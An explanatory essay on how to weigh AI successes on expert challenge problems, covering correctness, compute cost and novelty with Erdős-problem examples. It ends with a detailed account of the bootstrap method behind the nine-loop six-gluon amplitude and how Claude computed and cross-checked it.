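# Testing AI against hard expert calculations: what a success shows and what it does not

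## Three questions that a challenge problem can answer

A challenge problem is a problem from research practice used to test what an AI system can do. Some experts publicly pose a calculation one step beyond the current record, or a conjecture that nobody has settled. Others withhold a result of their own from publication so that no model can look it up. The practice spread in 2026, as AI systems became too capable for tests meant for students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) illustrates how quickly AI progressed. In the middle of 2025, the news was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, worked with its Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

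One challenge problem dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two selections have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1)) have this property. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that N could not be made much smaller than this, and would always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In 2026 OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose numbers are all below that fraction of 2^n. The headline "AI solves a problem that experts could not" would have been fair.

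That headline could mean three things, only one of which is established here. The first is that the AI reached a correct result that matters. It did, since a computer has checked every step of the proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, believe that this was the longest-standing of Erdős's open problems. The second is that the AI succeeded on a fixed budget. The run cost $405, over the $300 limit, because the meter used another model's lower prices, and Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the model's score. The third is that the AI found a new method, which nobody can yet say because mathematicians have still to digest the argument. The proof constructs a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero and gets the sets of numbers from those, though Bloom found it more natural to recast the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points).

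### Is the result correct, and does it matter?

The usual way to check an AI's calculation is to compare its answer with a reference answer, which is the expert's own result. This works well when the answer is a number or formula too specific to guess, but the reference answer can itself be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems fifty unpublished physics calculations and at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. The experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers turned out to be right.

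An open problem has no reference answer, so a proposed solution needs an independent check. The strictest check is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can verify every step. This shows whether the argument proves the statement in the file, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians cared about. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of them and noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

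No computer can certify that a result is significant, meaning that it is correct and that specialists would want it whoever produced it. Bloom applied much the same standard before any AI attempted the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, choosing only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Judging significance in advance is safer because a new success tends to look larger than it is. In August 2026, for instance, Claude raised a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and the bound is the proportion that mathematicians can prove lie there. According to Anthropic, it rose from 41.6% to 67.2%. The increase was large, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had to explain that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution,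 and Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to one.

### What did it cost?

A compute budget limits the machine time or money used in an attempt, including both running the AI model and running the programs it writes. Showing that a success fell within the budget requires a full account of spending, including on failed attempts, which can be expensive. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American about cases in which a group of language models consulting one another ran up almost $1,000 in charges and gave a wrong answer.

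The October release shows how much failed attempts can add to the cost of a result. Leech and colleagues estimate that the compute behind each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. They also report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved 372, or about one in eleven. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the spending per result was about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000. That may still be cheap for a theorem, but a department deciding whether to try the same thing would need the higher figure.

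### Did it need a new method?

"New" is too broad to be useful unless we distinguish degrees of novelty. The lowest degree is the known recipe, a published procedure that leads to the answer if someone carries it out correctly. For example, one problem in *TheoPhysEval* is to redo a published black-hole calculation in four-dimensional spacetime instead of five. The solver has to find the paper, adapt the equations and write a careful numerical script, but does not have to think of an approach.

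A challenge problem can also test whether an AI can combine known techniques in a new way. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the counterexample used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The AI's contribution was to recognize that these existing ideas could be used there.

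A new method is an idea or procedure absent from the literature that others can reuse on further problems. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) gives a clear human example. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula in radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on) solves equations of the fifth degree. His proof did not explain why some of these equations can be solved in radicals and others cannot, and no list of examples could have explained it. Évariste Galois assigned to each equation a group of permutations of its solutions and showed that a structural property of the group determines whether the equation can be solved in radicals, and this work led to group theory.

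Only specialists comparing the solution with the literature can say which grade it belongs to, and even they can report only that they found no precedent. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, attempted such a comparison for 38 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release. For each problem, an AI picked out up to three devices in the proof, traced what they did there, and looked for the most similar devices in earlier work. Xie's grades are "new", "new combination", "incremental" (a refinement of an established technique) and "unclear". Many of the verdicts are some form of combination, and the proofs repeatedly apply published theorems in unfamiliar settings. A few devices are graded "new", including the central argument of a manuscript on why no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Xie calls all of these grades provisional, and for some problems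 the AI relied partly on existing knowledge instead of a new search.

Software cannot yet remove the need for this work. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out two problems with using *Mathlib*, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, as a register of what is already known. Trivial theorems that nobody bothered to enter would count as new, and so would results that mathematicians have published only in ordinary prose.

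Whether AI systems can reach the top grade at all is in dispute. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* said in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques. Xie's "new" verdicts, from October, are some evidence that this has changed, though hardly conclusive. Gangloff goes further than Epoch AI and suggests that current systems may be unable in principle to invent new kinds of concept, because they only recombine existing moves. Gangloff concedes that this premise is a conjecture from an observed pattern.

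### How much a success counts

One rule applies to all of these cases. A success supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the hypothesis were false. Call the hypothesis H. The measure of support is the likelihood ratio:

P(success | H) / P(success | not H)

The numerator is the probability of the success if H is true, and the denominator is its probability if H is false. Multiplying the odds of H before the success by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

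Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain AI can find new methods, and a separate 20% chance that it can carry out long recipes without a mistake. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Problem the AI solves | Hypothesis H | P(success given H) | P(success given not H) | Ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known recipe is enough | It can find new methods | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 21% |
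| A known recipe is enough | It can carry out long recipes | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 80% |
| No known technique is enough | It can find new methods | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 71% |

The top two rows describe the same event. Solving the problem is strong evidence that the AI can follow a long recipe but almost no evidence that it can find new methods, because an AI that can't would have done nearly as well. The bottom row shows that a test can be informative even when the AI would probably fail it. Failure would lower the 20% only to between 18% and 19%.

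H also has to be specific. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes the general claim as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some research tasks with some success rate. Each "some" is a blank to fill in, and a success can be good evidence for one version of the claim but no evidence for another.

### Other explanations for a success

Everything in the bottom row of the table depends on the figure of 0.01, which a tester can justify only by ruling out other ways to reach the answer. Several of the usual gaps in the evidence that Tao lists leave such ways open.

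If people guide an AI system through a problem, its success may be partly theirs. The system under test is usually an agent, meaning a language model with software that lets it run programs, keep files and sometimes search the web. In an autonomous run, people give the agent no scientific guidance after the first prompt. In the first round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set ten problems from their own unpublished work, public efforts solved three, while Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggests the difference may come from better unreleased models, better software around them, or undisclosed input from human mathematicians. Undisclosed human input would not show that the companies' AI was more capable.

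Contamination means that the answer, or most of the argument for it, is in the material that the model trained on or can look up. Adamczewski and Bloom treat it as a matter of degree. At one extreme the model reproduces a solution it has already seen, and towards the other it recombines published results in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Setting an open problem rules out the first extreme, since no complete solution exists to copy, but nine-tenths of the argument may still be in a paper that nobody had connected with the problem.

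The strength of the evidence also depends on the denominator, the total number of problems attempted, including failures. Suppose an AI solves either 5% or 1% of problems, and we want to know which. A company tries 300 and announces that it has solved one, without mentioning the others. At least one success was practically certain at the 5% rate, but it was also 95% likely at the 1% rate, so the announcement barely helps to tell the two rates apart. Had the company reported 15 successes out of 300, that result would have been about 240,000 times as likely at the 5% rate as at the 1% rate.

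Some teams publish their success rate. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. This is 2.5%, against about 9% for OpenAI's October release, but the comparison means little because the problem sets were so different. Tsoukalas and colleagues attempted whatever Erdős statements volunteers had already written in Lean, some of them variants or parts of a single problem, while OpenAI drew its problems from most areas of mathematics.

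### Four meanings of "hard"

People can lack quite different things when they find a problem hard. When an AI solves the problem, it seems to have whatever they lacked, so reports understandably treat the three questions as one.

Sometimes experts lack the time to solve a problem. A laborious problem has a known method of solution, but the method has many steps, and an error is possible at each one. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem in their collection would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in adjacent specialties considerably longer. Solving a laborious problem is evidence of accuracy and wide reading.

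Other problems can stay open for decades because hardly anyone is working on them. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, says that many of those AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the site popularised them. He says the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A conjecture's age is therefore weak evidence of its depth, unless there is also a record of serious attempts.

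Most readers probably take a hard problem to be one where an idea is missing. For centuries mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other four, when they needed the idea of a consistent geometry in which the postulate fails. We would learn a lot about new methods from a success on such a problem, but it is difficult to recognise one beforehand. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel (2026) remarks in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise warn that a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed.

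Finally, a problem may have a known method of solution that seems to need more computing power than anyone can get. Von Hippel had this kind of problem in mind when setting the nine-loop amplitude, a particle-physics calculation, as a public challenge in 4 gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (August 2026). A success on such a problem is ambiguous in its own way. The AI may have found a more efficient route, which could be a new method, or the known method may have needed less computing power than people thought.

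## The nine-loop amplitude: why it was hard and why it was chosen as a test

Von Hippel asked for the nine-loop calculation, the next in a particle-physics series that had reached eight loops in 2023. Whether an ordinary computer could do it depends on the method, and physicists do not use brute force for these calculations.

### Amplitudes and loops

Physicists use a scattering amplitude to compute the probability that particles interact in a given way. Suppose two gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, collide and four come out. The amplitude is a function of the energies and directions of all six, and the square of its size gives the relative probability of that outcome.

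In realistic theories nobody can write this function down exactly, so physicists build it up as a series in powers of a number that measures the strength of the force. The first term covers the simplest ways the process can happen. In later terms extra particles appear and vanish along the way, and their lines form closed loops in the diagrams physicists draw. Each further loop is one more level of correction. The momentum running round a loop can take any value, so each loop requires a four-dimensional integral over all of them. At nine loops that is an integral over 36 variables for each of an enormous number of diagrams.

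These corrections can be large. Dixon (2026), a physicist at the SLAC laboratory in California who has led much of the record-setting work on amplitudes, gives the example of Higgs boson production at the Large Hadron Collider, where the predicted rate rises by a factor of two or three between the first approximation and the third correction. Even so, most calculations stop at two or three loops, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

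### A theory simple enough to push further

The nine-loop problem belongs to a simplified theory, planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), which describes the strong force, is also a Yang–Mills theory. The N=4 version has four supersymmetries, the most that a theory without gravity can have. They relate gluons to partner particles so that many complications cancel. "Planar" means that physicists let the number of colours (the charges of the strong force, of which nature has three) grow very large, so that only diagrams that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines contribute.

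No known particles follow this theory, but physicists use it as a testing ground because its answers are simple enough to find and still resemble those for real particles. Dixon and Li (2026) describe one such resemblance in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, for a process that couples a Higgs boson to gluons. The most mathematically intricate part of the QCD answer agrees with the N=4 answer through three loops, which is as far as the QCD calculation goes, compared with eight loops for the corresponding calculation in N=4.

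Symmetry fixes the N=4 amplitudes for four and five particles, so the first interesting case has six. Once physicists have divided out some infinities that massless particles always produce, what remains is a series:

E = 1 + g²E₁ + g⁴E₂ + … + g¹⁶E₈ + g¹⁸E₉ + …

Here g² measures the strength of the force. Each coefficient is a function of three variables, û, v̂ and ŵ, which are ratios built from the energies of groups of particles. The challenge was to find E₉ for the simplest arrangement of the gluons' spins.

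Specialists had a reason to want E₉ before anyone thought of it as a test for AI. In most quantum theories a series like this eventually diverges, but this one should converge when g² is below 1/16, and each coefficient should then eventually be close to −16 times the one before. Dixon and Li show that a related quantity has nearly settled to this ratio by eight loops, at least in one region, but the six-gluon amplitude has not yet settled when û is large. Another term would help show whether it does.

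### The bootstrap

The textbook way to find E₉ would be to draw every nine-loop diagram and do the integrals. McLeod, Capuano and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Disordered Universe 2025* that such integrals are often too difficult to evaluate directly. With the bootstrap, physicists avoid them by writing down every function that could be the answer, putting an unknown number in front of each, and using known physical conditions to work out the numbers. Von Hippel, who worked on several of these calculations before becoming a writer, describes the method on the blog 4gravitons as "guesswork", in which one starts with a plausible answer and hones it.

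The candidates are polylogarithms, functions that come from repeated integration. The simplest is the logarithm. To make a more complicated one, divide an existing polylogarithm by t − a for some a, and integrate:

G(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ; z) = ∫₀ᶻ G(a₂, …, aₙ; t) dt / (t − a₁)

The number of integrations is the function's weight. An L-loop amplitude has weight 2L, so E₉ has weight 18.

Physicists handle such functions through their symbols, which are sums of words in a fixed alphabet. Repeated differentiation gives the letters of each word, starting with the last. Differentiating a polylogarithm undoes one integration and leaves functions of lower weight, each multiplied by the derivative of a logarithm. The argument of that logarithm is the last letter of the word. Differentiating again gives the letter before it, and so on until only numbers remain. For example, the dilogarithm Li₂(z) obeys d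 Li₂(z) = −ln(1−z) d ln z, so its symbol is the two-letter word (1−z) ⊗ z with coefficient −1.

For the six-particle amplitude, the alphabet has nine letters: û, v̂, ŵ, 1−û, 1−v̂, 1−ŵ, and three more complicated ones, y₁, y₂ and y₃, which turn into their inverses under mirror reflection. E₉ needs 18-letter words, and there are 9¹⁸ of them, or about 150 quadrillion. The bootstrap is practical only because the physical conditions eliminate nearly all of them.

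A form factor, a simpler relative of the amplitude, shows how this works and can be calculated by hand at one loop. It describes a process much like a Higgs boson turning into three gluons, and its alphabet has six letters, a to f. Dixon (2025) lists the rules in *Another 8 Loop Form Factor in Planar N=4 SYM*. At one loop, each word has two letters, so there are 36 possible words.

1. The first letter must be a, b or c, because causality restricts where the function can have a jump. The last letter must be d, e or f. Nine words are left.
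2. The pairs ad, be and cf may not occur. Six words are left: ae, af, bd, bf, cd and ce.
3. Swapping the three gluons must not change the answer, and such swaps turn any of the six words into any other. All six therefore have the same coefficient.
4. One unknown remains. Comparison with a limit that physicists can calculate independently sets it to −2.

At two loops there are 1,296 possible words, and 12 of them appear in the answer.

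The six-particle amplitude must satisfy more conditions of the same kinds. Its words may begin only with û, v̂ or ŵ. The order of differentiation must not affect the result. The Steinmann relations, which date from 1960, forbid certain successive jumps. If the function has jumped because one group of particles could form a real intermediate state, it cannot then jump because a partly overlapping group could. *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality* (Dixon and Liu, 2023) shows how strong these rules are together. There are about 31 billion words of 11 letters, but the space of candidate functions at that weight has only 1,885 dimensions at the level of the symbol.

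Further conditions fix the coefficients of the surviving candidates. For instance, a separate theory predicts how the amplitude must behave when two of the particles fly almost parallel. Every such condition is a linear equation in the unknown coefficients, so the physics problem becomes a very large linear system. For one eight-loop form factor, Dixon and Li split each 16-letter word in the middle and allowed 1,495 functions for the front half and 403 for the back half, which gave 602,485 unknowns. Exact fractions tend to become unmanageably long when a computer solves so many equations, so Dixon and Li worked with remainders after division by a ten-digit prime and reconstructed the true fractions at the end.

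### From three loops to seven

Anastasia Volovich and three colleagues brought the symbol into the study of amplitudes in 2010. Dixon, James Drummond and Johannes Henn used it to reach three loops the following year. By 张's count, the next five loops took twelve years.

Most of the progress came from reducing the number of unknowns or finding more equations to fix them. The four-loop calculation of 2014 drew on a new and much more complete theory of the near-parallel limit. In 2016, a group that included Dixon and von Hippel reached five loops by imposing the Steinmann relations, which ruled out many candidates that earlier work had kept. Six and seven loops followed in 2019, after physicists found further restrictions on which functions can occur.

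The 2019 work also exposed a weakness in the method. Some of its conditions are patterns noticed at lower loops and do not follow from any principle. 4gravitons' *Hexagon Functions V* (2019) describes a relation between different configurations of particles that had held for several loops, including the fifth. The group assumed it would hold at six loops, but it failed because of a function that has no counterpart at lower loops and that passed almost every test they tried. Anyone extending the method by one loop therefore has to watch for new behaviour as well as do the algebra.

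### Reading the answer backwards

Physicists obtained the eight-loop amplitude indirectly, through a relation called antipodal duality. In 2021 Dixon, Ömer Gürdoğan, Andrew McLeod and Matthias Wilhelm noticed that reversing every word in the symbol of the Higgs-like form factor, then translating the letters, gives the symbol of the six-gluon amplitude. The translation uses an equivalent version of the amplitude's alphabet, in which the letters â to f̂ replace the first six. For example, the form-factor word b ⊗ d becomes d ⊗ b when reversed, and then â ⊗ ê when translated, apart from a numerical factor.

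The duality is useful because the form factor is easier to compute. The form factor has two variables and six letters, while the amplitude has three variables and nine letters, and by 2022 the same four physicists had bootstrapped the form factor to eight loops. However, the duality holds only on a two-dimensional surface inside the amplitude's three-dimensional space of û, v̂ and ŵ, where the momenta of the six gluons all fit into three of the four dimensions of spacetime. On that surface y₁, y₂ and y₃ all equal 1 and drop out of the symbol.

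Dixon and Liu therefore had two main jobs. The first was to reverse a symbol of 1,671,656,292 terms. They did it in pieces and confirmed that the reversed symbol had as many terms as the original.

The second step was to extend the answer off the surface by finding all the words that contain a y. Solving for these all at once would have involved 236,175 unknowns. Dixon and Liu instead solved for them in layers, according to where the y's stood in the word, and the largest layer had 58,128 unknowns. The duality left very little freedom. An ambiguity can arise only from a function that vanishes everywhere on the surface, and there are no such functions up to weight 10, one at six loops, three at seven and nine at eight. The one at six loops is probably the function that caused the trouble in 2019. Extrapolating this pattern to 27 at nine loops would be risky, because the same sort of guess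 failed then. Symmetry and a few known limits removed the remaining ambiguities.

After that, Dixon and Liu still had to find constants that the symbol does not record, with another 53,033 unknowns in the largest step. The finished amplitude matched an independent prediction for the point where û, v̂ and ŵ all go to zero, and it passed several other checks. The duality had only been observed through seven loops, so these checks tested it too. Dixon and Li still describe the duality as not well understood.

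### Where the computing goes

The table gives two measures of how the problem grows. The middle column, from *Hexagon Functions V*, gives the size of the six-particle answer written out in full. The right-hand column, from Dixon and Li, is for a second form factor closely related to the Higgs-like one. They define each function by its derivatives, those derivatives by their own derivatives, and so on. The column gives the largest number of independent functions needed at any level of this nesting.

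| Loops | Six-particle answer written out | Independent functions in nested form |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 MB | 13 |
| 4 | 15 MB | 29 |
| 5 | 300 MB | 57 |
| 6 | too cumbersome to store | 112 |
| 7 | too cumbersome to store | 242 |
| 8 | impractical to write out | 519 |

The written-out answer grows by a factor of 20 or 30 with each loop. The symbol of the Higgs-like form factor grows at a similar pace, from 12 terms at two loops to 1.67 billion at eight, or about 23-fold per loop on average. At that rate, it would have nearly 40 billion terms at nine loops. In nested form, however, the number of functions only about doubles with each loop.

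Two months before von Hippel's post, Dixon and Li wrote that antipodal duality would be "indispensable" for getting the six-gluon amplitude beyond eight loops. Reaching nine loops this way would mean bootstrapping the form factor at nine loops, reversing its symbol, and then extending the result off the surface. The last step is also difficult because of the limited catalogue of candidate functions for the amplitude. In 2023 the usable catalogue stopped at weight 11, so Dixon and Liu had to describe their weight-16 answer through its fifth derivatives. The nine-loop answer has weight 18, so it would require seventh derivatives or a bigger catalogue.

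The computing bottleneck is thus the memory and time needed to store these objects and solve the linear equations. As a rough estimate, if the numbers of front halves and back halves both double from eight loops to nine, the number of unknowns grows from 602,485 to about 2.4 million. The schoolbook method of solving n equations takes around n³ steps, so it would take 64 times as long as at eight loops, and the full table of coefficients would fill about 46 terabytes. Practical methods do much better because nearly all the entries in the table are zero and the software need not store them.

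### The challenge

In June 2026 physicists held a conference in honour of Dixon. In a talk there, according to 4gravitons, Volovich declared the nine-loop calculation "a benchmark" for measuring any "AI takeover". Von Hippel credits that talk and other discussions at the conference with the idea for the challenge.

The challenge appeared on 4 gravitons on 7 August. It begins with a familiar pattern, in which scholars doubt what AI can do until it succeeds in their own field. Von Hippel accepted the risk of repeating the pattern and listed results that would change the mind of someone who works on amplitudes: the six-particle amplitude at nine loops, an answer to whether N=8 supergravity diverges at seven loops, or one more loop in the calculations used for gravitational waves or particle colliders. He said the student-level results that AI had produced in the field so far would not be enough.

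N=8 supergravity is a theory of gravity with the largest possible amount of supersymmetry. Attempts to combine gravity with quantum mechanics usually produce infinities that physicists cannot absorb into a finite number of measured constants. In this theory the known symmetries rule out such infinities below seven loops but would allow one at seven. If none appeared there, the theory would look much more like a consistent account of quantum gravity. The seven-loop calculation is very hard, partly because gravity has no planar version and all the crossed diagrams count. Physicists usually build gravity amplitudes from super-Yang-Mills amplitudes that include the crossed diagrams, and progress on those is slower than in the planar case. Carrasco, Edison and Johansson (2021), in *Maximal Super-Yang-Mills at Six Loops via Novel Integrand Bootstrap*, needed new techniques to handle the rapidly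 growing number of diagrams at six loops. Their result was a four-particle integrand, the expression one has before doing the integrals.

An AI could answer the yes-or-no question "Does it diverge?" correctly by luck, so a checker would need to see the calculation or at least the coefficient of the infinity. Nobody could guess E₉, though, and the independent predictions for its limits make an error easy to catch.

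Von Hippel argues that an AI that solves such a problem with the resources of an ordinary academic has found a way around a computational limit that everyone took to be real. The computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of loops, or even faster, and specialists could solve these problems with known methods and no new ideas if they had far more computing power.

Many of the most frightening AI scenarios have an AI design self-replicating nanobots from computer models of molecules, or manipulate people by simulating their minds. Critics have replied that no one could build enough computers for this. Von Hippel thought that an AI that got around such a limit in physics would weaken this objection, and that this mattered more than whether its ideas were new. A computational limit also seemed a more reliable measure than the difficulty of an idea. Von Hippel's personal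 reason was having heard some well-informed people predict that superintelligence was imminent and others predict that AI would soon hit a ceiling, and wanting to see a language model make progress on a familiar kind of problem that von Hippel knew was hard from trying something similar.

The step from amplitudes to nanobots is doubtful even if the earlier steps in the argument hold. Physicists study planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills because it is full of hidden simplicity, and much of the progress from three loops to eight came from finding more of it. People don't study the brain for its simplicity, so another shortcut in this theory would be impressive but would be little evidence of whether shortcuts exist for simulating a brain.

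### Was the known recipe too expensive?

The argument also assumes that the known recipe would not fit an academic's compute budget, which von Hippel stated without testing. If it would fit, an AI could succeed by following the recipe carefully, and its success would not show whether it can get around a computational limit. The August post gave no figures for how much machine time or money an academic has, or for how much the recipe would need at nine loops.

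There were good reasons to believe the premise. Von Hippel had worked on these calculations himself. The written-out answers had been growing more than twentyfold with each loop, and three years after the eight-loop result nobody had published a nine-loop one.

But the published record contained at least as much evidence against it. The alarming growth is in the written-out answers, which physicists stopped using years ago. In simplified form, the six- and seven-loop results of 2019 took 80 MB, less than the 300 MB that the five-loop result had needed in the old form. Rearranging the work can also save as much as a better computer would. Under the schoolbook rule that solving for n unknowns takes n³ steps, Dixon and Liu's decision to solve for 58,128 unknowns at a time instead of 236,175 reduced the work in the largest step by a factor of about 67. By June 2026, Dixon and Li had solved a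 system ten times the size of that layer, using a software package that Li had put online for anyone to use.

The three-year gap is weaker evidence of computational difficulty than it looks, because other things can also delay a calculation. *Hexagon Functions V* says the 2019 result was a long time coming and attributes the delay to the difficulty of running a large collaboration. People got distracted by other projects, disagreed about what the paper should say, and struggled to find a time to talk across time zones. An AI that speeds up this part of the work saves valuable labour, but that doesn't show it can overcome computational limits.

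In *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), von Hippel explains that he had expected nine loops to need a novel technique to avoid the computing cost, and accepts that it did not. Somebody could have checked that premise in August by timing the main steps at seven and eight loops and extrapolating, but the check came only when Claude completed the calculation within the month. The problem had a clear recipe, "honed and explained over multiple papers". The computing cost about $1,000, and at least 90% of that went on running the language model. The calculation itself therefore cost $100 or less, which is well within an academic's means.

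Claude does not seem to have found a shortcut that reduced the computing power needed. Von Hippel estimates that the whole job would have taken about a tenth of the computing power if a person had written the code, and mentions another group that got most of the result at around the same time with much less help from AI.

So the premise was false, and the challenge tested whether an AI can carry out a long, error-prone recipe, not whether it can get around a computational limit. The supergravity problem might have suited the original purpose better, since physicists have no comparably efficient bootstrap for it, but someone would still first have to estimate how much computation the known methods need. Von Hippel claimed no more than this for the result, and wrote in September that he had not learned much from it about the bigger questions.

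## How Claude computed the nine-loop amplitude, and what that shows

At the end of August 2026, two physicists at Anthropic told von Hippel that Claude had met the challenge. Anthropic announced the result on 25 September in a guest post by von Hippel. Dixon, who had checked the calculation in the meantime, wrote an addendum.

### One prompt and several days

*Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the run in detail. The two physicists used Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, inside Claude Science, a system the company built for researchers. Their prompt asked in a single sentence for the six-particle amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory at nine loops, and it did not mention a method.

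One of the physicists then told Claude that nobody would be around for the next few hours, and that it should keep going until someone stopped it and report its progress every four to six hours. Claude worked for several days. According to 张, after the prompt they asked only for these progress reports.

If that account is complete, the run was autonomous. Telling an agent to carry on is some help, since agents often stop early or wait for approval, but it supplies no physics and any user could do it.

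Claude could not have copied the answer either, because Dixon had Claude's result by 1 September and the first nine-loop data that 新智元 mentions went online on 17 September. But Claude could find the method in the literature, the bootstrap that Dixon and others had developed.

### Two routes to the same function

Claude calculated the amplitude twice, once by a direct bootstrap, which works in the space of candidate functions for the six-particle amplitude itself. Claude wrote the programs in Python using SymPy, a free library for algebra.

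The last direct bootstrap of this amplitude, in 2019, stopped at seven loops. Physicists reached eight only by using antipodal duality, and Dixon and Li still expected to need it for anything higher. If 新智元's description is right, Claude's direct calculation surprisingly went two loops past the 2019 result without using the duality.

The other calculation extended the eight-loop strategy to nine loops, bootstrapping the form factor and then converting it. Claude turned the whole problem into linear equations, without evaluating any Feynman integrals, and solved them in whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. It could check the result by repeating the work with different large primes, because a mistake in reconstructing the true values from one prime would almost certainly show up with another.

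On this route, extending the old procedure to nine loops gave 1.85 million unknowns, and 新智元 reports that the system was too big to fit in memory. Claude used antipodal duality to guess part of the answer in advance, and this guess and symmetry together cut the unknowns to 76,000. 新智元 does not say which part Claude guessed. Claude may have relied on the duality reversing words, so that whatever physicists know about how the amplitude's words begin also restricts how the form factor's words can end.

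Reducing the system from 1.85 million equations in as many unknowns to 76,000 unknowns would shrink a full table of coefficients, at eight bytes per entry, from about 27 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good workstation. By the schoolbook rule that solving time grows as the cube of the number of unknowns, the smaller system would be about 14,000 times faster to solve. Practical methods would change these figures, but the smaller system was also only about an eighth the size of the one that Dixon and Li had solved at eight loops for a related form factor.

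The physical conditions then left exactly one solution. Converting it back into the amplitude gave more than 30 billion terms on the surface where the duality applies, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

The two calculations produced more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, and 张 reports that all of them agreed. The number is far below 30 billion, presumably because the comparison used a compact form of the function rather than the written-out symbol. Agreement on this scale cannot be luck, and it makes a programming error in either calculation very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a mistake common to both, because the same model wrote both sets of programs and relied on the same literature, so it could have misread a convention or a limit in the same way twice.

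If the direct route really did not use antipodal duality, the agreement between the routes is also a small result, because it tests the duality at nine loops.

### Dixon's two weeks of checking

Dixon received the result on 1 September and spent two weeks checking it before confirming that it was correct. He was well prepared to do so because his group had been training its own transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict amplitudes at higher loops. According to 新智元, the group's principle was that it had the tools to test any candidate a machine produced. Claude had delivered the answer in the group's own file format, which Dixon took as a courtesy.

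新智元 reports the verdict but does not list the tests. Independent predictions for the amplitude's limits provide several strong tests, and von Hippel says on 4gravitons that Anthropic happened to pick a challenge that was particularly easy to verify.

Dixon remarked that while he was verifying Claude's result, Claude was verifying all of his group's earlier work. The calculation tested that work because its inputs included function spaces and patterns taken from lower loops. A bootstrap has far more equations than unknowns, so if one of those inputs had been wrong, the equations would most likely have had no solution.

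Anthropic put the calculation files on Zenodo, a public repository for research data, so any specialist can test the answer without trusting Anthropic or Dixon. However, 张 cautions that physicists still have to examine the details of the method independently.

We can tell more easily than in most cases that specialists wanted this result, because some of them were already trying to get it. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist in the same group as Dixon, wrote on X that he had just learned that Anthropic had scooped them. He was not too surprised, but wished the group had had the time and resources to work on the problem. His account suggests that the calculation remained undone because nobody had put in the large amount of work it required. This is more modest than 新智元's description of the same period as years of helpless struggle against nine loops, and it fits the rest of the evidence better.

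Von Hippel had assumed that a company would talk to an academic before working on the problem, as AI companies had mostly done until then. He says he was "more than a little blindsided" when Anthropic solved it before contacting Dixon. He has since told Anthropic to approach the scientists involved before trying anything else on his list, partly out of politeness and partly so that they can make sure the company has understood the problem and has a plan for verifying the answer. Such a plan happened to exist for the nine-loop calculation.

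### What each cost figure covers

Reports of the cost range from $100 to several thousand dollars. The figures are compatible, because they cover different things.

| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $100 | 新智元 | Running the Python programs for the direct bootstrap, equivalent to renting 96 CPUs for a week |
| About $1,000 | 4gravitons | Von Hippel's round figure for getting the result |
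| $1,000 to $2,000 | 张 and 新智元 | One route, including the language model, at the prices an ordinary customer pays |
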